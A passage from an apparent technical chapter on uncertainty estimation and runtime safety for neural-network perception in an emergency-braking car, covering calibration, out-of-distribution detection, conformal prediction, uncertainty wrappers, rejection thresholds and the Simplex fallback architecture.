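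The woman with the large umbrella is clearly visible, but the training data contain nobody like her. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic, and developers can reduce it by collecting more data. The network could give a confidence value of 0.7 both for her and for the blur. For the blur, that value may be an accurate frequency based on many similar images, while for the woman with the umbrella the network is extrapolating.

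An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. The system runs all of them and averages their outputs. Suppose five networks return these values:

| Image | Values from five networks | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Dark blur | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Woman with umbrella | 0.20, 0.46, 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.70 |

The averages are equal, but the disagreement in the second row is a sign that the training data did not settle the answer.

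Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar spread from a single network. The system runs the network many times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of neurons each time, and averages the results. Both methods require much more computation than running one network once. In their image experiments, Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks and 128 dropout runs per image, though five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit. Even five networks need five times the computation of one, which is a lot for a car that processes ten images a second.

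Disagreement is also an imperfect signal. Networks trained on the same data lack the same examples, so all five may mistake the umbrella for a bush.

Distance-based scores instead measure how far a new image is from the training images. Because even half a step by a pedestrian changes many pixels, researchers compare features, which are the outputs of a late layer of the network, rather than raw pixels. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes two versions. One uses the distance to the nearest training example, and the other estimates the density of training examples around the new image.

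Distance scores can miss new kinds of object because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Dietterich shows an experiment in which a network learned six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10. Most images from the other four categories ended up near the centre of the feature space, away from the known classes, but many landed among images of a known class, where a distance score does not flag them. Dietterich considers such methods mature and expects better features from networks trained on very broad data, but says that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new.

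### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers test methods for detecting such inputs by mixing ordinary test images with images from another dataset and giving each image a score, often just its confidence value. They then report two figures:

- AUROC is the probability that a random ordinary image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.
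- The false positive rate at 95 percent is the share of unfamiliar images that get through when the cut-off is low enough to accept 95 percent of the ordinary ones.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles and tested it on pictures of house numbers. The network's average confidence on the house numbers was 0.80. Using confidence to separate them from CIFAR-10 images gave an AUROC of 0.85, but the cut-off that accepted 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78 percent of the house numbers.

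They trained a second network to give low confidence on random noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. The table compares the two networks.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training: average confidence | Ordinary training: share let through | Noise training: average confidence | Noise training: share let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% | 0.26 | 12% |
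| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.76 | 72% | 0.76 | 71% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 67% | 0.75 | 68% |
| Random noise | 0.83 | 82% | 0.10 | 0% |

The extra training did not reduce accuracy. It solved the problem for noise and mostly solved it for house numbers, but it made almost no difference for CIFAR-100 pictures and classrooms. Unfamiliar objects on a street probably resemble those pictures and classrooms more than they resemble noise.

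Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, a relu network's confidence value approaches 1 in almost every direction as the input is multiplied by a growing factor α. The network is a linear formula within each of finitely many input regions, so the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the differences between scores grow in proportion to α. If the scores there are 2α, α and 0, the confidence value is 0.665 at α = 1, 0.867 at α = 2 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling cannot prevent the value from approaching 1, because α can outgrow any fixed temperature.

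Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. They therefore scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until the network reached 99.9 percent confidence, then forced them back into the permitted range. The CIFAR-10 network still had more than 95 percent confidence on 99.9 percent of these images. A car's camera would hardly ever record anything like them, so the results for house numbers and classrooms are more relevant to driving. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra class to the network removes the problem far from the training data.

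Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that many methods treat high uncertainty, or a large distance in feature space, as if it meant that an input was out of distribution. The network should report high uncertainty for the dark blur, even though the blur is an ordinary image from the car's normal surroundings. Conversely, an unfamiliar object can closely resemble a familiar one. Li and colleagues find that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not remove this mismatch.

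For the braking system, whether the network's answer is wrong matters more than whether the image is unfamiliar. If the network correctly detects the woman with the umbrella, it does no harm that she is unfamiliar. Out-of-distribution detection is therefore only a substitute for detecting errors, and studies that measure how well it separates two datasets do not show how many mispredictions it would catch.

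### Calibration when conditions change

Ovadia and colleagues tested how well models stay calibrated under distribution shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five intensities. The table gives the ECE across all 80 distortions. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the results exceeded.

| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
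|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Calibration got worse for every method as distortion increased, and good calibration on undistorted images usually did not mean good calibration on distorted ones. Temperature scaling helped, but under strong distortion it helped much less than ensembles did.

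The image networks in that study had 20 and 50 layers, and some later designs behave differently. Guo and colleagues had found that calibration worsened as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues then compared 180 image classifiers on 79 datasets and found that some of the newest were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, and that their calibration worsened more slowly under shift. This was good evidence that the trend Guo and colleagues found was not inevitable.

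The trend reversed again with the next generation of networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the older network.

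Hekler and colleagues also found that the newer networks became better calibrated under shift. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. But the newer networks were underconfident to begin with, and shift generally raises confidence relative to accuracy, so part of the improvement came from one error cancelling another. Developers who correct the initial underconfidence lose that benefit. At the two highest levels of distortion, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

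These results make it hard to predict even whether a new network will be overconfident or underconfident. They may not apply to other kinds of images, since Hekler and colleagues found in four sets of medical images that a network's basic architecture mattered more than its generation. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) still describes dangerous overconfidence on shifted images as a significant challenge.

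### Detectors on the road

A classifier gives each image one label, but the camera network is a detector and has to find an unknown number of people. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detection under changed conditions, finds that detectors are often badly calibrated. Their confidence values may be too high or too low, and the error can vary with an object's class, size and position in the image. A detector could therefore be well calibrated for cars but not for distant pedestrians.

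Correcting the confidence values does not repair the detections themselves. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) summarise two earlier studies. In one, by Kuzucu and colleagues, recalibration cut a detector's calibration error on street scenes with artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made its boxes less accurate. In the other, by Oksuz and colleagues, a detector moved to a different collection of driving images missed 58.1 percent of the objects, while only 13.2 percent of its boxes were wrong. Taylor and colleagues' own early results are similar. With a confidence cut-off chosen on clear days to miss at most a fifth of objects, a widely used detector missed 28 to 36 percent at night.

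*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a way to improve the confidence values of detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from camera and lidar data. The method compares the detector's internal features with those from normal data and adjusts the confidence values accordingly. The developers, who tested the method themselves, report better calibration than with the alternatives they tried, both on normal data and on data with ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

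Calibration also covers only the boxes a detector draws. Suppose a set of images contains 200 pedestrians. A detector draws 100 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9, and 90 of them are correct. Its ECE is zero, yet it has missed 110 pedestrians. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that work on recalibrating detectors mostly ignores missed objects.

### Confident mispredictions

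A wrong output with high confidence is especially dangerous, because later software cannot tell from the confidence value that the output is wrong. In the braking system, this could be a box that is drawn around a shadow and gets a value of 0.99, or a region that contains a pedestrian but gets a value of 0.01, which amounts to 99 percent confidence that nobody is there.

A perfectly calibrated model still makes confident mispredictions. Calibration means that one in every hundred outputs with a confidence of 0.99 is wrong. If the model processes ten images a second and produces one such output per image, it makes 360 confident mispredictions an hour.

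The errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. It is right in 80 of its 200 "pedestrian" answers and 720 of its 800 "no pedestrian" answers. Overall it is right 800 times, as calibration requires, but only 40 percent of its "pedestrian" answers are correct. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026) reports this problem in a system that detects pedestrians by sound. The ECE was about 0.07, yet only about 18 percent of the "pedestrian" predictions were right. The "pedestrian" predictions were overconfident, the "no pedestrian" predictions were underconfident, and the two errors largely cancelled in the average.

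A rare group's errors can have little effect on the ECE, just as they can on an average miss rate. If people with large umbrellas account for 100 of 100,000 tested regions, and the network is 98 percent confident each time that nobody is there, these errors add at most about 0.001 to the ECE. The maximum calibration error may not reveal them either, because it also averages over everything in a bin. A confidence of 0.98 describes how often such outputs are right across all the regions that receive it, even though they are always wrong for the people with umbrellas in this example.

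Unfamiliar inputs can make confident mispredictions common. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes to the test. The classifiers had no labels for the added classes, so every prediction about them was wrong and should have had low confidence. Even the best method was right on less than 65 percent of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

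Developers can look for such problems by measuring calibration for each group, such as children or pedestrians at dusk. This takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 independent outputs without an error to show with 95 percent confidence that a group's error rate is at most 0.1 percent. Developers also have to think of the group in advance, and those who collected no training images of large umbrellas are unlikely to have tested for them.

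## Using confidence values as safety evidence

Confident mispredictions limit what a confidence value can contribute to safety, but they do not make it useless. If most of the network's errors have low confidence values, the car can reject those outputs and respond cautiously, for example by slowing down. A safety claim that relies on this has to show that

- errors among the accepted outputs are rare enough, both on average and for groups such as pedestrians at dusk;
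- the car can respond safely to the rejected outputs, and there are few enough of them for it to remain usable;
- some other part of the system deals with pedestrians for whom the network draws no box.

### Rejecting uncertain answers

In an invented example, a network classifies 10,000 test images by whether a pedestrian is in the car's path, and 200 of its answers are wrong. The developers reject every answer with a confidence value below 0.9.

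| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,460 | 40 | 8,500 |
| Rejected | 1,340 | 160 | 1,500 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

The error rate among accepted answers falls from 2 percent to 0.47 percent, or 40 errors in 8,500. Those 40 errors are the safety problem, because the car acts on them as if they were correct. At ten images a second, the same proportions would mean 144 accepted errors an hour. The car must also respond to the 1,500 rejected answers, 1,340 of which were correct. It would reject an answer every two-thirds of a second on average, so it cannot brake hard each time.

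The 0.47 percent error rate is an estimate. With 40 errors, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 0.61 percent, provided the images are independent and the developers chose the threshold using different images.

With the 0.5 threshold in the running example, the car treats a box with a value of 0.4 as if nobody were there. It accepts the answer "no pedestrian" with very little confidence. To reject uncertain answers instead, the system needs a third outcome, such as "unsure" for values between 0.1 and 0.9.

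### The risk-coverage curve

A stricter threshold usually leaves fewer errors but also fewer answers. Coverage is the share of answers that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

```
coverage(t)  =  answers with confidence ≥ t  /  all answers
risk(t)      =  wrong answers with confidence ≥ t  /  answers with confidence ≥ t
```

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold *t* changes. The table extends the invented example to a third point.

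| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 200 | 100% | 2.00% |
| 0.9 | 8,500 | 40 | 85% | 0.47% |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 24 | 60% | 0.40% |

If every wrong answer had a lower value than every right one, the developers could reach zero risk by rejecting 200 answers. If the values contained no information about errors, the risk would stay near 2 percent at any coverage. The curve depends only on how the values rank the answers. Temperature scaling does not change the ranking of yes-or-no answers, so it cannot improve this curve. It can, however, make the values better predictions of the error rate.

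Raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.99 rejects another 2,500 answers to remove 16 errors. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) derives a condition for comparing two such rules. In effect, rejecting more is better if the share of errors among the extra rejections exceeds the harm of a rejection divided by the harm of an error. That share is 10.7 percent for the first 1,500 rejections and 0.64 percent for the next 2,500. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if an error does more than about 156 times as much harm as a rejection. That may well be true if the error is a missed pedestrian and a rejection only makes the vehicle slow down slightly.

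### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the developers of the network that sorts image patches into pedestrians, cyclists and background want a probability of 95 percent, they set the permitted miss rate α to 0.05.

1. They collect *n* labelled images that they did not use for training, here 999.
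2. For each image, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the softmax value of the correct class. A high score means that the network gave the correct class a low value.
3. They sort the scores and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 950th. Suppose it equals 0.85.
4. For a new image, the system returns every class whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every class with a softmax value of at least 0.15.

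If the softmax values are 0.93 for pedestrian, 0.05 for cyclist and 0.02 for background, the prediction set contains only "pedestrian". If they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and the car can brake without determining which label is correct.

The method guarantees that

```
1 − α  ≤  P( the set contains the correct class )  ≤  1 − α + 1/(n + 1)
```

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 999 calibration images and the new image is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it is among the lowest 950 with a probability of 95 percent. This reasoning makes no assumption about how good the network is. A poor network gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its sets are larger.

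Exchangeability fails if the developers calibrate on summer images and the car drives in winter. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes this problem in its bound for a monitor that should raise an alarm when perception fails:

```
P(missed alarm)  ≤  δ  +  1/(|A| + 1)  +  TV
```

Here δ is the miss rate that the developers chose and |*A*| is the number of calibration examples. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in use. With δ = 0.05 and 99 examples, the bound is 6 percent if conditions have not changed and 26 percent if TV is 0.2. Developers can't directly measure TV for camera images, so they can't calculate the bound that applies in use.

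Even without any shift, the 95 percent is an average over all images. Suppose 90 percent of the images show daylight and 10 percent show dusk. If the sets contain the correct class for 99 percent of daylight images and only 59 percent of dusk images, the average is still

```
0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59  =  0.95
```

Developers can calibrate separately for dusk if the car can recognise dusk and they have enough images of it. For a miss rate of α, they need at least 1/α − 1 images. With fewer, the position in step 3 is greater than *n*, and the only safe set is the one that contains every class. A miss rate of 0.1 percent therefore requires at least 999 images per group, and a rate of 10⁻⁹ requires about a billion.

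The guarantee also applies to all the sets taken together, whereas the car acts mainly on those with a single class. Suppose half of all images get a set of two classes that always includes the correct one, and the other half get a single class that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Overall, the sets contain the correct class 95 percent of the time, as required, but the error rate for single-class sets is twice the permitted 5 percent.

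### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE developed a method that does not use the network's own confidence value. An uncertainty wrapper is software around a finished model that estimates, from the conditions in which the model is working, how likely the current output is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes two models inside the wrapper, one for the quality of the input and one for whether the input is within the intended scope. For the braking system, developers might build a wrapper like this:

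1. They choose factors that affect the error rate and that the car can measure while driving, such as brightness, rain and the size of the box.
2. They fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about these factors, which sorts labelled images into groups with different error rates.
3. On separate images, they count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
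4. They add a scope compliance model, which estimates how likely it is that the car has left its operating domain.
5. While the car is driving, the wrapper finds the group for the current image and combines the two estimates.

Suppose the group for rain at dusk has 12 errors in 600 images. The measured rate is 2 percent and the 95 percent upper bound is about 3.2 percent. If there is a 1 percent chance that the car is outside its operating domain, and the wrapper cautiously counts every output there as wrong, the estimate is

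```
1 − (1 − 0.032) × (1 − 0.01)  ≈  0.042
```

In this framework, an uncertainty estimate is "dependable" if it is a justified upper bound at a stated confidence level. An assessor can read the decision tree and check how many images support each estimate, which is impossible for a softmax value.

The estimate is still an error rate for a group, so it can hide differences within that group. A woman with a large umbrella in daylight gets the same low uncertainty as everyone else in daylight, unless umbrellas were included as a factor. The groups also have sharp boundaries, so a slightly darker image can fall into another group and get a very different estimate. If a tree has 20 groups, each with a 95 percent bound, about one of those bounds is probably too low.

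There is some evidence that wrappers work. According to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Jöckel and Kläs compared them with deep ensembles in 2021 and found wrappers especially useful in difficult conditions, such as when training data were limited. Kläs helped develop wrappers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues applied one to flow cytometry, a laboratory technique for analysing cells, so that users could decide whether to rely on a result.

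*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) evaluates such estimates by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

```
Brier score  =  variance  −  resolution  +  unreliability
```

Variance depends only on the model's error rate. Resolution measures how far the estimates for individual cases differ from the overall error rate, and unreliability measures how far they differ from the observed error rates. A detector that assigns the correct average error rate to every box has no unreliability but also no resolution. The paper separately reports overconfidence, the part of unreliability that comes from estimates that are too low. Overconfidence matters most for safety, because estimates that are too high only make the car more cautious than necessary.

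### Fail-controlled classifiers

A group around Andrea Bondavalli at the University of Florence assumes that every classifier will sometimes be wrong and tries to control what happens when it is. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) defines a fail-controlled classifier as one with added components that reject suspected errors. The rest of the system then receives no answer instead of a wrong one and can at least detect that an answer is missing.

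One design, the safety wrapper, combines an input checker, which looks for unusual inputs before the system uses the classifier's answer, with an output checker, which compares the answer's confidence value with a threshold. The wrapper rejects the answer if either checker finds a problem. Khokhar and colleagues evaluate the wrapper by the share of errors it rejects and the share of its rejections that were errors. In the invented example above, these are 80 percent and 10.7 percent respectively.

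They tested their designs on tables of measurements and on images. For the tables, they left some kinds of attack or fault out of the training data, so these were unknown to the classifier. The results below use a confidence threshold of 0.8 and give error and rejection rates as percentages of all inputs. A random forest combines many decision trees, and logistic regression is a simpler method based on one weighted sum.

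| Data and classifier | Checks | Errors before | Errors after | Rejected | Rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks, random forest | Threshold only | 12.3% | 12.3% | 0.1% | 29.7% |
| Network attacks, random forest | Threshold and input checker | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 43.9% |
| Network attacks, logistic regression | Threshold only | 24.5% | 1.7% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Metro system faults, random forest | Threshold and input checker | 12.6% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 99.2% |
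| Software errors, random forest | Threshold and input checker | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52.3% |

On the same data, a confidence threshold of 0.8 rejected almost none of one classifier's answers and most of another's. An assessor therefore cannot infer anything about safety from a threshold until somebody has measured its effect on that classifier.

The metro result is close to ideal, but the test data favoured the input checker. Unknown faults made up 12 percent of the data, about the same as the classifier's error rate, and the checker rejected all of them. Most of the classifier's errors were probably on unknown faults, which this checker happened to recognise easily.

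Khokhar and colleagues also measured rejections on the unknown inputs alone. For the random forest, the confidence threshold rejected 0 to 4 percent of them across the three sets of tables, while an input checker rejected 82 to 100 percent. This is good evidence that a separate check can find unfamiliar inputs that a confidence value misses.

The evidence for images is less clear. A threshold on one network's confidence rejected 90 percent of the unknown images in one dataset but only 26 and 32 percent in the other two. An input checker reportedly rejected 83 to 99 percent of unknown images. Since these made up a fifth of each test set, the checker should have rejected roughly 18 percent of all images, but its reported average rejection rate is 3.2 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile as published, though they may come from different sets of altered images.

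One design passes each rejected input to another classifier until one accepts it. One such sequence rejected 73 percent of the unknown network attacks. Khokhar and colleagues then added a final decision tree that always reports a confidence of 1, and the rejection rate fell to zero.

*Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the group, describes a monitor that combines several signals. For images, these include the highest softmax value, agreement with other networks, and how accurately another network can reconstruct the image after compressing it. A second classifier, trained on other datasets, uses these signals to decide whether to reject an answer. With this monitor, the error rate of AlexNet, an older image network, fell from 16.69 to 3.28 percent on photographs of food. On photographs of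 flowers and faces, the monitor removed only a small share of the errors. A developer therefore cannot assume that a monitor trained on other datasets will work on a new one.

Agreement with other networks accounted for 48 percent of the measured importance of all the signals, compared with 18 percent for the highest softmax value. But the system has to run those other networks too, and classification took about five times as long.

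### Do confidence values belong in a safety argument?

Some engineers would leave confidence values out of the safety argument because the values are unreliable. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list unreliable confidence information as a concern, but they also discuss possible mitigations and don't rule out using it. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) extends earlier lists to fourteen concerns and says that anyone who proposes a mitigation should state which concern it addresses and to what extent.

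The strongest reason to leave confidence values out of a safety argument is that they come from the same weights and training data as the errors. The network may therefore miss the woman with the umbrella without reporting low confidence, and a check that relies on the confidence value would then miss the error too.

A car can still use confidence values even if the safety argument leaves them out. It can slow down when the network is uncertain, and developers can measure how often the whole system fails with this feature switched on. They would then claim only the measured failure rate. However, an assessor cannot see how much of the safety depends on the confidence threshold, or which conditions would make the threshold stop working.

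A more permissive view is that a confidence value is a runtime signal, like a reading from an imperfect sensor, and needs evidence of its own. Developers would claim that, in tests on independent images from the operating domain, the threshold rejected at least a certain share of the errors, not that a particular box is 93 percent likely to be right. The claim covers only the kinds of error that occurred in the tests. Khokhar and colleagues similarly treat the classifier as an unreliable component that needs support from other mechanisms. Once the car is in service, the manufacturer can track the share of rejected images as a safety performance indicator.

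Other researchers want to base quantitative claims on the confidence values. Rueß and Burton suggest that an emergency-braking system attach confidence levels to the position and motion of every relevant object, and perhaps also to the claims that it has classified the objects correctly and that there are no "ghost" objects. It could then use these levels to choose its action. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (2023) looks for regions of the input space where the number of misclassifications is controlled probabilistically. Sayin, Zoppi and colleagues conclude in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that calibration and rejection provide "a robust notion of confidence".

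Confidence values are worth having because the risk changes from moment to moment. A car that relies only on its average error rate must either drive slowly in clear daylight or take too much risk at dusk. But each value stands for a frequency in some group of similar situations, and somebody has to choose the group and collect the data. By the rule of three, showing the error rates required at high integrity levels would take an impractical amount of data. Calibration is also hard to call robust in general, because Ovadia and colleagues found that it got worse for every method tested as distortion increased.

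The evidence best supports treating confidence values as a signal. The threshold tests show that developers cannot take them at face value, but can remove many errors by rejecting low-confidence predictions once they have measured the effect of doing so. Quantitative claims are justified where developers can define a group of cases, count its errors and show that the car is still in the conditions where those errors were counted. Unlike a softmax value, an uncertainty wrapper makes all of this explicit.

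### Validating an uncertainty estimate

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean have examined what such evidence would involve. Their second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), uses the example of a network that detects other aircraft in camera images. The report is research and does not bind EASA.

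Developers first have to say which set of cases a probability refers to. A 95 percent confidence interval is produced by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95 percent of measurements. This does not mean that the true value has a 95 percent chance of being in one particular interval. A claim about a network's uncertainty therefore has to specify which images it applies to.

Cima and colleagues accept softmax values as a measure of uncertainty only if they are calibrated, and say developers should always analyse the calibration carefully, especially if tracking software uses the values. They add that it makes sense for a network to predict its own uncertainty only on inputs from the distribution it was trained for. Developers therefore need a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. They also need to analyse the detector statistically, much as they do the network, and estimate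 how often it misses such inputs.

Numerical outputs such as distances do not come with a confidence value. A network that minimises the squared error learns to predict the average distance given the image, which could be too far half the time. Quantile regression trains it to predict a more cautious value. For a true distance *y* and a prediction *q*, the loss could be

```
0.05 · (y − q)   if y ≥ q
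0.95 · (q − y)   if y < q
```

This penalizes overestimating the distance 19 times as heavily as underestimating it by the same amount. The average loss is lowest when the true distance is below *q* only 5 percent of the time, because at that point raising *q* slightly adds as much loss from overestimates (0.95 × 5 percent) as it removes from underestimates (0.05 × 95 percent). The braking rule could then use *q* as the distance. But this result assumes perfect training, which developers usually can't achieve, so Cima and colleagues want them to verify such methods by experiment.

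Engineers often estimate the uncertainty of a physical measurement by repeating it. This doesn't work for a network with fixed weights, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Cima and colleagues suggest using successive video frames, adding noise to the image or running an ensemble instead. Successive frames help less in scenes with little training data, because errors there tend to persist from one frame to the next, so developers should also check average errors on subsets of the data. The chapter on uncertainty gives no maximum acceptable calibration error.

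### An experiment to settle the dispute

To test these views against each other, developers could fix the network and its rejection threshold, and state in advance an upper bound on the rate of accepted errors in each of 20 conditions, such as rain at dusk. An independent team would then record new drives in the operating domain. For each condition, the team would choose and include situations the developers had not seen. It would use lidar and human reviewers to establish where the pedestrians were. The team would also test a simpler rule that rejects the same share of images using only brightness, rain and distance.

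The possible results would support different views:

- If the confidence threshold rejects no more errors than the simpler rule, developers can leave confidence values out and lose nothing.
- If it rejects many more errors, but the accepted error rate often exceeds the stated bound, the values are useful as a signal but cannot support quantitative claims.
- If the bounds hold about as often as the developers promised, even with the new situations, quantitative claims are justified for this network in these conditions.

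With 20 independent bounds at 95 percent confidence, about one should fail by chance, and the probability of four or more failing is less than 2 percent. The team would need about 60,000 accepted answers from separate scenes, all of them correct, to confirm by the rule of three that the error rate is at most 0.1 percent in every condition. Khokhar and colleagues already test their classifiers on kinds of input left out of training, but they do not state in advance what error rate should remain.

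## Designing the system so that a wrong prediction does no harm

When the car rejects a doubtful answer from the network, another component has to keep the car safe. If that component works whatever the network outputs, developers can make their safety claim about this simpler component and no longer need to show that the network is right.

*Safety*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning, illustrates the idea with safety researcher Nancy Leveson's example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets high prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin. Making a network more accurate is like thickening the walls, because mistakes become rarer but the remaining ones do as much harm as before.

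### The Simplex arrangement

Suppose the car in the running example now drives itself, and a second network chooses its speed and steering. Emergency braking can then serve as the valve. The Simplex architecture, which engineers originally developed for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, has four elements:

- an untrusted controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee (the driving network);
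- a fallback controller, which is simple enough to verify (full braking);
- a monitor, which observes the state of the system (the car's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle);
- a switching rule, which determines when the fallback takes over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the untrusted controller. Full braking only has to keep the car safe, not get anyone to the station.

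The switching rule must act while the fallback can still work. Suppose the monitor runs ten times a second, and the driving network can accelerate the car by at most 3 m/s². Let *s(v)* be the stopping distance at speed *v*, with half a second of reaction time and the wet-road deceleration of 4 m/s². The monitor accepts the network's next command only if

```
d − x  ≥  s(v′)
```

Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *x* is the furthest the car can travel before the next check, and *v′* is the highest speed it can reach by then. At 15 m/s, *x* is about 1.5 metres and *v′* is 15.3 m/s, which gives a stopping distance of 36.9 metres. The brakes therefore take over when the obstacle is less than 38.4 metres away.

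Engineers can prove by induction that this rule is enough for stationary obstacles. Assume that at one check the car can still stop in time. If the monitor accepts the command, the rule ensures that the car can still stop in time at the next check. If the monitor rejects it, the car brakes immediately and stops in time by assumption. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe whatever the network commands, and the proof does not depend on the network's weights.

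Moving obstacles need a more cautious rule. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the system calculates a reachable set, which contains every position a vehicle could occupy in the near future. The safety controller takes over if the car's reachable set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's reachable set. A pedestrian who can walk at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 4 metres after two seconds, so on a busy street the car would have little room to drive.

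### Building the monitor and fallback

The proof assumes that the monitor always runs on time, even if the network crashes or responds late. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) put both controllers on one chip and separate them with a hypervisor, which divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors are in the other, so a fault or cyberattack on the Linux side should not reach them.

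Nesti and colleagues tested this design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of states from which the fallback is certain to recover, and the monitor switches before the pendulum leaves that set. The rover was too complex for this, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The tests are good evidence that the switching works in real time, but they give little information about how often a car's monitor would fail to detect an obstacle.

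In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for returning control to the network and a step that retrains the network after it outputs an unsafe command. Engineers can prevent rapid switching by using two thresholds. For example, the brakes could take over below 38.4 metres and release control only above 45 metres. Retraining invalidates earlier measurements of the network's failure rate, but the proof about the monitor still holds because it doesn't depend on the network.

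Engineers disagree about how much to prove in advance. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some put most of the verification effort into the monitor and fallback, while others make no assumptions about the fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the fallback. In one of its case studies, neural networks control a group of F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. Like any such guarantee, this one depends on how accurate the model of the aircraft's motion is.

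### When a checker can be proved correct

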